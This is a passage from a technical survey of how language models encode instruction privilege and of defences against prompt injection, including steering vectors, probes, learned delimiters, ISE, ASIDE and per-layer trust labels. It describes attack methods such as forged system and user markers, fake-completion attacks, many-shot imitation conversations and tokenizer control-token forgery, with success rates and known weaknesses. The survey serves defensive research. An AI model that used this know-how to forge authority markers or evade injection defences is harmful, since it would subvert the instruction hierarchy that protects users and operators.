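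This is the best evidence so far that a declaration changes a command's hidden states in a way that can make the model obey the command. The hidden states change while the text stays the same, so the change in obedience can't come from the frame acting by a separate route outside those states. But the vector contains everything that differs between the two versions of the command, including any trace of the headers' formatting and any general sense that the text is an instruction. The experiment can't show which of these differences causes the model to obey. It also can't show that genuine role tags use the same vector, since both declarations were ordinary text inside a tool message.

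A random vector is also a weak control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a task vector with other vectors of equal size. In a Llama model, the task vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the task vector scored 0.54 and a random vector only 0.18, but three non-random comparison vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67. With only the random control, the Qwen result would have looked specific to the task. For the declaration experiment, a better control would be the difference between two headers unrelated to roles.

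The steering experiments differed in two main ways. Mogford studied imitations of the model's reasoning, where the attack has to overcome a refusal, while the later group studied commands that pretend to come from a user. The five people who had told the original authors that steering failed had tested only the reasoning attack. The vectors were also built from different sources. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) treats the source as a separate variable. It compares vectors built from a prompt, a prompt with its answer, and an answer alone, using either the last token or an average over all tokens. The declaration vector came from the exact tokens whose authority was in question.

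*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) used a similar approach to study whether models believe a claim more when an outside source endorses it than when the user does. It took the difference between the two attributions, removed the part common to all endorsements, and added the remainder only to the tokens that named the endorser. This shifted answers in both directions while the claim's text stayed the same. The experiment tests belief in claims, not privilege, but its method of isolating the attribution would also suit experiments on commands.

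### Which instruction wins a conflict

Another approach starts with the model's behaviour and looks for what predicts it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to reply in JSON (a data format) and to reply in plain English. They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message, and used a program to check which one the reply followed.

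Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in 10% of conflicts with the user message. It was 29 percentage points less likely to follow an instruction in the system message than the same instruction placed first in a user message that contained both conflicting instructions. In the same comparison, gpt-oss-20b was 20 points more likely to follow the instruction when it was in the system message, and Gemma 4 31B was 45 points more likely.

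Although Llama usually followed the user's instruction, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict which of the conflicting instructions it would follow. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes, was 0.97. Because Llama follows some kinds of instruction much more readily than others, a better baseline than guessing, which gives 0.5, is a classifier given only the conflicting instructions, their phrasing and which message each was in. That classifier reached 0.80, so the hidden states contained information about the outcome beyond those facts. The probe and the baseline scored 0.95 and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.93 and 0.77 for gpt-oss-20b.

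Balp-Straffon and colleagues found the direction in three ways. The simplest is the difference between the mean hidden states for the two outcomes, $\delta = \mu_{\text{system}} - \mu_{\text{user}}$. The most accurate corrects this for the spread of hidden states within each outcome:

$$\theta = \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the classes. They also fitted a logistic regression. At their best layers, the plain difference reached an accuracy of 0.81, the corrected one 0.97 and the regression 0.92. Yet the vectors were far from parallel. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. On average across layers, its absolute value was 0.02 for the plain and corrected differences, 0.07 for the plain difference and the regression, and 0.30 for the corrected difference and the regression.

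A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let the class means differ by 10 on one axis, where individual hidden states vary with a standard deviation of 6, and by 1 on another, where the standard deviation is only 0.2. Then

$$\delta = (10,\, 1), \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \left(\tfrac{10}{36},\, \tfrac{1}{0.04}\right) \approx (0.28,\, 25).$$

If the variation follows a bell curve, the plain difference classifies about 80% of cases correctly and the corrected direction over 99%, but the cosine between them is only 0.11. The corrected direction relies almost entirely on the quiet axis. If later layers respond mainly to the noisy axis, steering along the corrected direction will barely affect them. A large push will take the hidden state far outside its normal range on the quiet axis, which may damage the reply.

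The results of steering Llama are consistent with this. On four of the conflicts, each also tested with its instructions swapped, the unsteered model complied with the system message 13.2% of the time. The best separator raised this to only 15.6% and introduced refusals and repetition. The most successful vector, the average of four logistic regression probes at layer 12, one for each conflict, raised compliance to 53.0%. At a slightly lower steering strength, the average reached 39.5%, while the individual probes reached only 11% to 26%. Averaging presumably cancels features specific to one conflict, such as a tendency to write lists, and keeps what the conflicts share.

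These percentages count only coherent replies. Without this restriction, one setting appeared to reach 27.6% compliance even though 98.3% of its output was repetitive loops. The checking program also accepted some coherent replies that broke the instruction. A strongly steered model that had to write in the present tense switched to the future tense, which passed because the program mainly looked for past-tense verbs. In two of the eight combinations of conflict and order, steering had almost no effect.

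Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested the vector on the same four conflicts it came from, so it may not work on others. In Qwen and gpt-oss-20b, probes trained on one category of conflict averaged only 0.50 and 0.56 on other categories, so those models probably don't have a single direction for "the system message wins". More importantly, these probes detect what the model is about to do. A model could follow the system message because of its authority or because JSON is easier to produce, and the outcome would be the same.

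Results from other work on conflicts are mixed. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* describes a probe that detects whether a model is carrying out its original task or an injected instruction, and reports that the signal generalises across models, injection templates and benchmarks. Steering along one direction significantly reduced successful injections while preserving the general ability to follow instructions. But *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) found that conflicts between system and user occupy a different subspace from conflicts involving social cues such as expert authority or majority opinion. Steering vectors built from the social cues increased compliance with instructions from any role, and so did random vectors. A vector that makes a model more obedient in general would be a poor defence, since it could also make the model more likely to follow the hidden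 command on the insulation page.

### Identical instructions in different channels

*Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) tested whether the channel itself affects obedience by placing identical malicious instructions either in the user's message or in material from a tool, with the same tools available in both conditions. Five open-weight models advertised by their developers for agent work complied 52.5% of the time when the instruction was in the user's message and 40.9% when it was in tool material. For five general-purpose open-weight models, the figures were 77.7% and 41.9%. The models therefore respond to where an instruction arrives, but compliance fell by only 12 to 36 percentage points, even though tool text is supposed to have no authority.

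Where an attack appears within the tool channel also seems to matter. On the agent models, attacks in a tool's description, which the model reads when choosing a tool, succeeded 53.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for attacks in a tool's output. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data. However, the 50 description attacks and the 24 output attacks were different cases, so part of the gap may come from differences between the attacks.

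They then examined hidden states in Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, using only the attacks on tool descriptions. For each case they wrote a harmless version of the same length, because their first harmless versions were shorter and probes could distinguish them perfectly from the malicious ones by length alone. With matched lengths, a probe trained and tested in one channel separated malicious from harmless prompts with an accuracy of 0.87 to 0.99 in Llama. Accuracy was much lower between channels: at layer 64 of 80, a probe trained on user messages scored 0.50 on tool prompts, no better than guessing, and the reverse transfer scored 0.55. Transfer was also close to chance in GPT-OSS.

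Patching gave a different impression. Syed and Yasaei copied the last token's hidden state from the malicious run into the harmless one and vice versa. In Llama, this had no clear effect at layer 32, but at layers 48 and 64 it moved the next-token prediction in the expected direction. The two runs predicted different first tokens in only 6 of the 50 cases. Patching the malicious state into the harmless run changed the token in five of those, and the reverse patch changed it in all six. In GPT-OSS, the effect grew with depth until the last layer, where patching completely reproduced the malicious run's prediction. That last result is inevitable, because the model predicts the next token from the state that the patch replaces.

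Syed and Yasaei interpret the disagreement as a sign that the model encodes the information non-linearly, so linear probes miss it. But linear probes were highly accurate within each channel, and they may have failed to transfer across channels only because each channel has its own direction. Patching a whole hidden state transfers everything in it, linear or not, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

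*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) supports the general idea more directly. It found that representations of instructions are linearly separable but influence the model non-linearly, by selecting which pathways the later layers use. If privilege worked this way, its effect would depend on the rest of the hidden state, so adding one fixed vector might make the model obey one command but not change its response to another.

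### Steering replies towards a permission class

A developer may not need to find the model's own trust direction to use these methods. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, move hidden states towards a region the application selects. Their permission classes are five company departments (human resources, finance, legal, sales, and research and development), and the same question should get a different answer depending on the user's department. These classes limit what a user may learn, whereas a privilege level determines whose instructions count. In both cases, though, the application already has the correct class, and the model should act on it.

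The preparation doesn't require training the model. For each class $p$, the researchers run sample questions and average the last token's hidden states to get an anchor $c_p$. They choose the layers where a probe identifies the classes most accurately and where the classes form the most distinct clusters. The best layers are near the middle of each model, such as layers 11 to 13 in Llama3-8B.

When a user asks a question, the system measures how far the hidden states are from the anchor for that user's class. It answers normally if the distance is below one threshold and refuses if it is above a higher one. Between the two, it steers:

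$$\hat h = h + \alpha\,(c_p - h) - \beta \sum_{j} (c_j - h),$$

where the sum covers the classes that the user may not access. The default settings are $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.02$. If the other four departments are all off limits, the formula becomes

$$\hat h = 0.48\,h + 0.6\,c_p - 0.02 \sum_j c_j.$$

Less than half of the original hidden state remains at each chosen layer, and most of what replaces the rest is an average of the model's representations of other questions from the same department.

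The table compares the method with two prompts, one that states no access rules and one that states them in full. Attack success is measured on prompts in which a user pretends to have another role, and the violation rate is how often restricted terms appear in replies.

| Model | Violations: no rules | Violations: rules in prompt | Violations: anchors | Attack success: no rules | Attack success: rules in prompt | Attack success: anchors |
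|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 90.3% | 27.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 89.4% | 31.0% | 8.4% |

The method added 10–25% to the response time. With it, 75% of Gemma's replies satisfied the user's legitimate request, compared with 81% with written rules.

It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from steering. When the researchers varied $\alpha$ in a separate test, the violation rate was 1.3% at both zero and the default of 0.6, with no consistent trend in between. Refusals above the upper threshold may account for much of the improvement. The researchers assume an attacker who can send unlimited queries and adapt to the responses, but they measured success only with prompts that impersonate a role or disguise a request. They do not report attacks that optimise the wording to keep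 the hidden state close to the right anchor while asking for forbidden material.

### Steering multimodal models

The command hidden in the insulation page could also be placed in a picture. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, built a defence for models that take images, video or audio as well as text. An attacker might place written instructions beside a photograph or insert a spoken command into a recording. Whichever form the command takes, the defence acts on hidden states in the language model that processes all the inputs.

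Lu and colleagues looked for a direction by giving each model an attacked input followed by either the correct answer to the user's question or the answer the attacker wanted. Linear probes on the last token told the two cases apart almost perfectly at most layers. This is limited evidence because the answer was part of the input, so a probe could succeed by recognising what kind of answer it was. Steering provides better evidence. In layers 8 to 18, moving hidden states one way made the models follow the user more and the attacker less, and moving them the other way did the opposite.

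The researchers also found more than one usable direction. They trained a second probe with weights perpendicular to those of the first, then a third perpendicular to both. For every type of input, at least two of the three probes were more than 95% accurate. Some directions that blocked the attack also made the model worse at the user's task, so ARGUS searches for a weighted combination of directions that makes the correct answer most likely under attack.

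The finished defence has three stages. A probe in the early layers first checks for an injected instruction, and the later stages run only if it finds one. ARGUS then steers the middle layers with a fixed strength for the first token of the reply. For later tokens it uses the smallest push that works. If $w \cdot h + b$ is positive when the model is following the attacker, and the target is a value of $-\tau$, then subtracting $\alpha w$ reaches that target when

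$$\alpha = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{w \cdot h + b + \tau}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\right).$$

The hidden state needs no push if it is already past the target. Finally, a probe in the late layers checks the finished reply and replaces it with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the attacker.

| Input | Attacker's task done: no defence | Attacker's task done: ARGUS without the final check | Attacker's task done: full ARGUS | User's task correct under attack: no defence | User's task correct under attack: full ARGUS | User's task correct with no attack |
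|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 25.1% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 30.9% | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Video | 28.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 25.4% | 37.8% | 37.6% |
| Audio | 12.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 45.6% | 58.0% | 65.7% |

Detection and steering together stop most attacks even without the final check, and restore much of the model's performance on the user's task. ARGUS adds 3 to 6 milliseconds per input. For images, using a second model to edit out the planted text worked slightly better but took almost 13 seconds.

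All the test attacks told the model to ignore its other instructions and print a set of random strings. Their wording differed from that of the training attacks but stayed the same throughout the test. Lu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had no access to the model's weights. ARGUS depends heavily on its early probe, because if an attacker's image or recording gets past it, ARGUS neither steers the model nor checks the reply.

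## Marking each token with its trust level at the input

In a standard model, a token's first vector carries no trace of its trust label. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a formula for what this costs. If trusted and untrusted tokens are equally common, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach from a token's first vector is

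$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_t \min\{p(t),\, q(t)\},$$

where $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the frequencies of token $t$ in trusted and untrusted text, and TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Pant and colleagues compared public collections of system prompts with 50,000 chat messages from users. For the Llama 3.1 tokenizer the sum came to 0.517, so even the best classifier would be wrong about 26% of the time. An attacker who deliberately chose words that are common in system prompts could push the error higher.

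Several methods therefore add the trust label before the first layer, either by placing new markers around each block of text or by changing the vector of every token in it.

### Learned delimiters

The smallest change is to train better markers. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LTBD*, short for Learnable Trust-Boundary Delimiters, add four tokens to the vocabulary. Two enclose the trusted instruction $I$ and two enclose the outside data $D$:

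$$x = [\,t_1;\; I;\; t_2;\; t_3;\; D;\; t_4\,].$$

Training adjusts only the vectors of the four new tokens and leaves the model's own weights frozen. If each vector has 4,096 coordinates, training adjusts 16,384 numbers in total.

The training data come from Alpaca, a collection of about 51,000 short tasks. Zhao and colleagues left half of the examples unchanged and planted commands in the others, wherever there was outside data to hold them. For each attacked example they recorded the model's answer to the clean version, $y^+$, and its answer under attack, $y^-$. Training then minimises

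$$-\log p(y^+ \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\big(\beta\,[\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first term keeps the model close to its normal answer, and the second makes that answer more likely relative to the one the attacker wanted. The constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the second term.

On four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the success rate of static attacks on the AlpacaFarm benchmark fell from 55–94% to zero. The training data included two of the three attack types in that test, so the results on other benchmarks are more informative. On SEP, where each example contains a different planted request, success fell from 74–87% to about 2%. On CyberSecEval2, it fell from 35–51% to 2–13%. The quality of ordinary answers mostly stayed level or improved slightly, although Llama 3.1 lost about 4 points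 on one of the two measures.

In a version without the second loss term, 23.1% of AlpacaFarm attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded when all four delimiters were at the start of the prompt, compared with 0.5% when they were at the boundaries. The model therefore uses the delimiters to locate the data, rather than just becoming harder to attack whenever they are present.

A delimiter marks a region of text but doesn't change the input embeddings of the tokens inside it, so nobody can decode the trust level of a word such as "send" on a web page from its embedding alone. Attention has to carry that information from the delimiter to the word, and the page's content can interfere with this.

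The most obvious attack is to forge the delimiters. Zhao and colleagues tested five forged patterns, and the highest attack success rate was 0.48%, but the training data contained the same five patterns. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, studied the markers in existing chat formats and found that a marker's authority comes mainly from its single learned vector. On Llama 3.1, the vector of the nearest ordinary token could substitute for it. The LTBD vectors start from random values, so a close match with an ordinary token is unlikely, though training does not prevent one.

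### A learned vector for each privilege level

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, label every token. Their method, ISE, gives each token $t$ a level $h_t$, which is 0 for system text, 1 for the user, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's own output. A small table $S$ holds one learned vector per level, and the model starts from the sum

$$x_t = E_t + S_{h_t},$$

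where $E_t$ is the token's usual vector. With four levels and 4,096 coordinates, the table has 16,384 numbers, the same as the four delimiters. BERT used a similar addition to mark which of two text segments a token belonged to. Wu and colleagues added a level for output because the model reads its own words back as it writes, and those words may contain instructions too.

A model must learn how a new vector should affect its behaviour, so Wu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights along with the table. They trained Llama 2 13B on two versions of Alpaca, one with ordinary tasks only and one with commands planted in half of the examples that had outside data.

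ISE helped even with training on ordinary tasks. Four static attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average against a model with special delimiters, and 34% of the time against one with ISE. The strongest attack adds a fake answer to suggest that the user's task is finished, then gives a new command. Its success rate fell from 93% to 60%.

After training on planted commands, a model with delimiters alone stopped 99% of these attacks, so ISE could add little. The difference reappeared when Wu and colleagues planted text at both the beginning and the end of the data, an arrangement not used in training. Attacks then succeeded 17% of the time with delimiters and 10% with ISE. Answer quality stayed within about 1.5 points in both cases.

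They also trained Llama 3 8B on about 200,000 conversations, after using GPT-4o to split 10,000 of the prompts into system, user and data parts. Resistance to prompt injection rose by 5 to 25 percentage points, depending on the training data. However, a weak model can score well on robustness. In tests where an attacker tried to extract the system message, the ISE model with the most basic training did best, partly because it followed instructions poorly and often printed only a fragment of the message.

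As in the earlier three-dimensional example, changing the label from user to data moves every word by the same amount, $S_2 - S_1$, but the final position also depends on the word. Wu and colleagues do not force this shift to be large enough to outweigh the differences between words. The better results against attacks suggest that the model uses the label, but this evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing models with different weights.

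### Role vectors against repeated examples

Another group of researchers tried role vectors on Llama 3 against an attack that fills a user's message with an imitation conversation. In it, an assistant repeatedly does something it should refuse to do. The more examples the message contains, the more likely the real model is to continue the pattern. If $L(n)$ is the negative log-probability of the bad reply after $n$ examples, then roughly

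$$L(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

Ordinary safety training raises $C$ but leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, so an attacker can compensate by adding examples. Going from one example to 100 divides $L$ by 10 if $\alpha$ is 0.5, but by only about 3 if $\alpha$ is 0.25.

The researchers added the model's existing vector for the word "user" to every user token and its vector for "assistant" to every assistant token, scaling each to the length of the token's own vector. Without further training, this flattened the curve but also made correct replies less likely. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples removed that side effect and kept the flatter curve. The same fine-tuning without role vectors had a smaller effect.

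A stronger version repeats the marking at every layer except the last. For a token with hidden state $h$, role vector $r$ and the other role's vector $r'$, both of length one, it computes

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r + \gamma \lVert h \rVert\, r - (h \cdot r')\,r'.$$

The second term removes the content's component along the role axis, and the third replaces it with a fixed fraction of the token vector's length. If $r$ and $r'$ are perpendicular, the coordinate along $r$ becomes exactly $\gamma \lVert h \rVert$ for every token. This is close to a content-independent axis, which simple addition does not guarantee. This version also flattened the curve more than marking the input alone.

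On a harmless task, continuing number sequences, the model with role vectors also gained less from additional examples than the model with ordinary fine-tuning. The role vectors may have taught it to learn less from examples in general, which helps during an attack but is a drawback otherwise. The researchers described these as early results, and they tested imitation conversations, not commands hidden in web pages.

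### ASIDE's fixed rotation

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, rotate the vectors of data tokens instead of adding to them. Instruction tokens keep their usual vector $e$. For data tokens, the software turns each successive pair of coordinates by 90 degrees:

$$R\,(e_1, e_2, e_3, e_4, \dots) = (-e_2,\, e_1,\, -e_4,\, e_3,\, \dots).$$

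The rotation preserves the length of the vector and always makes the result perpendicular to the original, because

$$e \cdot Re = (-e_1 e_2 + e_2 e_1) + (-e_3 e_4 + e_4 e_3) + \dots = 0.$$

The method adds no parameters because the formula fixes $R$ in advance. It reuses the vectors that the model learned in pretraining, and the software only has to swap their coordinates and change signs. Learning a separate vector for every token in its data role would add about 524 million parameters for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, and would require a large amount of correctly labeled text.

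ASIDE distinguishes only instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues suggest further rotations for a longer hierarchy but did not test more than two classes. Of the eight angles they tried on Qwen3 8B, 90 degrees separated instructions from data best. The two versions of a token are furthest apart at 180 degrees, where one is the negative of the other, so distance alone does not explain this result.

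### Addition and rotation in two dimensions

An example with two words and two-dimensional embeddings shows how the methods differ. Let the embedding of "loft" be $(1, 0)$ and that of "send" be $(0, 1)$. One method adds $(-2, -2)$ to the embedding of each word in web text, and the other rotates each embedding by 90 degrees.

| Word | From the user | From the web, with addition | From the web, with rotation |
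|---|---|---|---|
| loft | (1, 0) | (−1, −2) | (0, 1) |
| send | (0, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, 0) |

With addition, any word's two coordinates sum to 1 in user text and −3 in web text. With rotation, "loft" from the web has the same vector as "send" from the user, so a later layer cannot distinguish them from the vector alone.

Addition can fail in the same way. An offset of $(-1, 1)$ would also have moved "loft" to $(0, 1)$. However, training can make collisions impossible by lengthening the offset until it exceeds the distance between any two words, which no rotation can guarantee. But real layers rescale the hidden state before using it, so a long offset takes up most of the vector and leaves less room for meaning.

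Collisions after rotation are unlikely in thousands of dimensions. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 16 billion pairs of a rotated vector and an unrotated one. If all the vectors pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest pair would have a cosine of about 0.1, whereas a collision requires a cosine of 1.

Real word vectors aren't random, though, and for a given $R$, whether they can collide depends on which coordinates they occupy. If every word used only the odd-numbered coordinates, the rotation would move all of them to the even-numbered ones, and no collision could happen. If every word used only the first two, the rotation would keep them in the same plane, as in the example, and they could collide. A developer can check a finished model for collisions by comparing every rotated word vector with every unrotated one.

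Even without collisions, the rotation doesn't create a trust axis that is independent of content. Along any direction $u$, it changes a token's reading by $u \cdot Re - u \cdot e$, which depends on the token. In the example, the reading along $(-1, 1)$ changes from −1 to 1 when "loft" comes from the web instead of the user, but stays at 1 for "send". A linear probe can still work on average if the word vectors have a nonzero mean $\mu$. With the same words in both classes, the class means are then $\mu$ and $R\mu$, which are perpendicular and $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\mu\rVert$ apart. If the mean were zero, no linear probe at the input could beat a constant guess, even if every rotated vector differed from every unrotated one.

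### Separation and utility

The main test of ASIDE uses a score from *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. They run a model twice on the same material, placing a harmless request once in the instruction and once in the data. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the extra request asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" serves as a witness, since it should appear in the reply only if the model has answered the question.

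Let $y^I$ be the reply when the request is in the instruction, $y^D$ the reply when it is in the data, and $w$ the witness. Over $n$ examples,

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\#\{w \in y^I \text{ and } w \notin y^D\}}{\#\{w \in y^I\}}, \qquad \text{utility} = \frac{\#\{w \in y^I\}}{n}.$$

Suppose the witness appears in 600 of 1,000 replies when the request is an instruction, and disappears from 450 of those 600 when the request is moved to the data. Utility is then 60% and separation is 75%. A model that joined the two inputs together would have a separation of zero. The benchmark, SEP, has 9,160 such examples. Its requests are harmless and undisguised, so a high score means the model keeps instructions and data apart under ordinary conditions.

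Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 51,800 Alpaca tasks. The data contained no attacks, so that any improvement would come from the architecture. For comparison, they trained the same models with ISE and with a standard architecture plus special delimiters and a prompt explaining which part was data.

| Model | Separation: standard | Separation: ISE | Separation: ASIDE | Utility: standard | Utility: ISE | Utility: ASIDE |
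|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 36.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 57.3% | 66.3% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, ASIDE reached 83.1% and ISE 65.9%. The largest gain over the standard architecture was 44.1 percentage points, on Mistral 7B.

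Zverev and colleagues describe utility as comparable, which is true for the models in the table, but it fell from 70.3% to 63.0% on Llama 3.1 and from 45.0% to 25.3% on Mistral. They attribute the Mistral result to a brittle measure, because the model did slightly better than the standard one on AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares answers with those of an older model. ISE scored 1 to 8 points higher than ASIDE on AlpacaEval for all six models. Rotation separates instructions from data better than addition does, but seems to lower answer quality slightly more.

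### Static attacks

Although ASIDE was trained without attack examples, it reduced the average success of indirect injections on all four test sets. On BIPIA, a benchmark of commands planted in emails, web pages and other material, success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% for text and from 15.3% to 8.8% for code. On the structured-query attacks Wu and colleagues used, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1% with the command at the end of the data, and from 45% to 36% with commands at both ends. ISE did about the same as the standard architecture.

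Much of the improvement on the structured-query attacks comes from Qwen3 8B and Mistral. With the command at the end, attack success fell from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3 and from 33.4% to 9.6% on Mistral, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama 3.1 and from 44.3% to 43.7% on Llama 2 7B. The Qwen3 baseline is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 29 points over three runs.

Defense against direct injections, which a user types in, improved less. The average attack success rate fell by about 9 points on two benchmarks and 3 on a third, and did not change on the fourth. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) notes that ISE beat ASIDE on direct injection for Qwen3. It also recommends comparing each method with its own baseline, because ASIDE starts from base models without safety training.

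### When the label becomes readable

To find out where the models encode the distinction, Zverev and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. With ordinary prompts, the probe could have succeeded by recognising words typical of instructions, so the researchers replaced the data in half of the examples with an instruction from another task. They used 517 of the resulting prompts.

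In the standard model, the probe became reliable only after several layers. With ASIDE, its accuracy was 100% directly after the embedding step, before any attention, and stayed higher than in the other models throughout. ISE also began at 100%, but by the later layers it had lost most of its advantage over the standard model. The perfect scores at the input are partly a result of how the test works, because each combination of word and label has a single fixed vector there, so common words give the probe the same vectors in training and testing.

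A second probe used hidden states at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 to find a direction that represents "this is an instruction". In the standard model, 12% of data tokens and 39% of the tokens in planted requests scored positive. ASIDE reduced these to 5% and 15%. The content of a planted request therefore still affects how strongly the model represents it as an instruction, but the label reduces this effect by more than half.

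The best evidence that the model uses the label comes from changing it. Zverev and colleagues took 1,000 examples with a request planted in the data and removed the data label from the request's tokens alone by giving them their unrotated vectors. With the words, their order and the model's weights unchanged, the model carried out the request almost twice as often. This test meets the condition for use more directly than comparing separately trained models does. Some requests succeeded even with the data label, so the label is one of several influences.

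### Tests by other researchers

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested three models that the developers of these methods released. All three came from the same base model and differed only in how they separated instructions from data. The test set had 296 classification and question-answering tasks with a command appended to the data.

| Measure | Standard | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
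| Accuracy with no attack | 86.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% |
| Success of a plain command | 7.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Success with misspelled message boundaries | 74.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Success with a forged user message | 61.1% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Success with a forged system message | 98.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% |

ASIDE stopped nearly all the attacks but lowered accuracy on the legitimate task by 11.4 points, a larger drop than its developers' tests suggest. ISE lowered accuracy by only 1 point and helped greatly against forged boundaries, but it made the model more vulnerable to a plain command. ISE's measured benefit therefore depends on the mix of attacks, which may explain why Wu and colleagues found a clear benefit while the ASIDE experiments found almost none.

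Agents are a harder case than single questions. *Heads of Security* (2026) retrained ASIDE as a baseline for its own defence. After trying different training data and methods, including training on attacks, it chose to train on ordinary tasks with answers from a stronger model. ASIDE still made the models worse at calling tools. ASIDE's original training data consist of single exchanges, so the model never has to read a tool's output and decide what to do next. Longer training on agent tasks might fix this, but the published ASIDE results do not cover it.

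### What the application has to get right

All of these methods assume that something outside the model labels the text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* describes this as the job of the harness, the software that assembles the model's input and must place each piece so that its position conveys its privilege level. With ASIDE, the software passes in a list of text segments, each with the role "instruction" or "data". An email client would label the user's request as an instruction and the contents of every email as data, and a sender could not change that label by writing something in the email.

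The software then turns the segments into two lists of equal length, one of token IDs and one of labels. Any later step that cuts an old message, merges two segments or restores a saved conversation has to change both lists in the same way. If the lists are misaligned by even a few positions, the end of a web page could receive the user's label.

Delimiters also depend on the tokenizer encoding outside text as ordinary tokens. Yang and colleagues examined the tokenizers of 256 popular open models, and by default every one converted a control marker typed as text into the real marker. A standard option is meant to prevent this, but 56.6% remained vulnerable with it switched on. The option covers only tokens that the model's files declare as special, and it often misses the markers around tool calls and tool output.

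Operators may not notice the difference, because both encodings represent the same characters. Zhan and colleagues point out that the request and the audit log look identical either way. In their tests, encoding forged markers as ordinary tokens lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four model families.

Yang and colleagues propose processing outside text with an encoder that cannot turn any string into a control token, while the application inserts the real markers by token ID. This guarantees that outside text contains no real markers, but it doesn't guarantee that the model ignores imitations. On five ordinary models, forged user messages still succeeded 92.8% of the time, down from 99.9%. On the released ISE model, the change cut the success rate of forged user messages from 26.0% to 2.0% but raised the rate for forged system messages from 20.6% to 63.2%. A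 real system marker closes the current message, whereas an imitation leaves the command inside a message the model is about to answer. On ASIDE, attack success rates stayed at or near zero with either encoder, which suggests that labeling every token can make a model less dependent on the markers, provided the labels are correct.

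## Carrying the trust label through the layers

Learned vectors and rotations encode the trust label in a token's initial vector. The model then revises that vector at every layer, and nothing in a standard design keeps the label readable or makes later layers respond to it. Some newer designs therefore supply the label again at each layer, by adding it to the hidden states or by using it to control how much tokens of one class attend to tokens of another.

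### Why a label can fade

A layer adds its update to the hidden state, so it doesn't delete the label outright. But before a layer uses a hidden state, it rescales it. The most common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its $d$ coordinates,

$$N(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}},$$

and then applies learned scale factors. The result has the same length however long $h$ was, so what counts is the label's size relative to everything else in the vector. If the label $o$ is perpendicular to the content $e$, its share of the length is

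$$\frac{\lVert o \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert o \rVert^2 + \lVert e \rVert^2}}.$$

When both have length 1, the share is 71%. Once the layers' updates have made the content ten times longer, it is 10%.

The trust label doesn't inevitably fade, because a later layer could still pick up a small component if its matrices amplify that direction. Kariyappa and Suh (2025) present fading as a hypothesis in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, and one of their training problems supports it. Label vectors of the usual starting size worked for Llama models but gave poor robustness on Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden states are much larger. Starting with vectors five times larger improved the defence.

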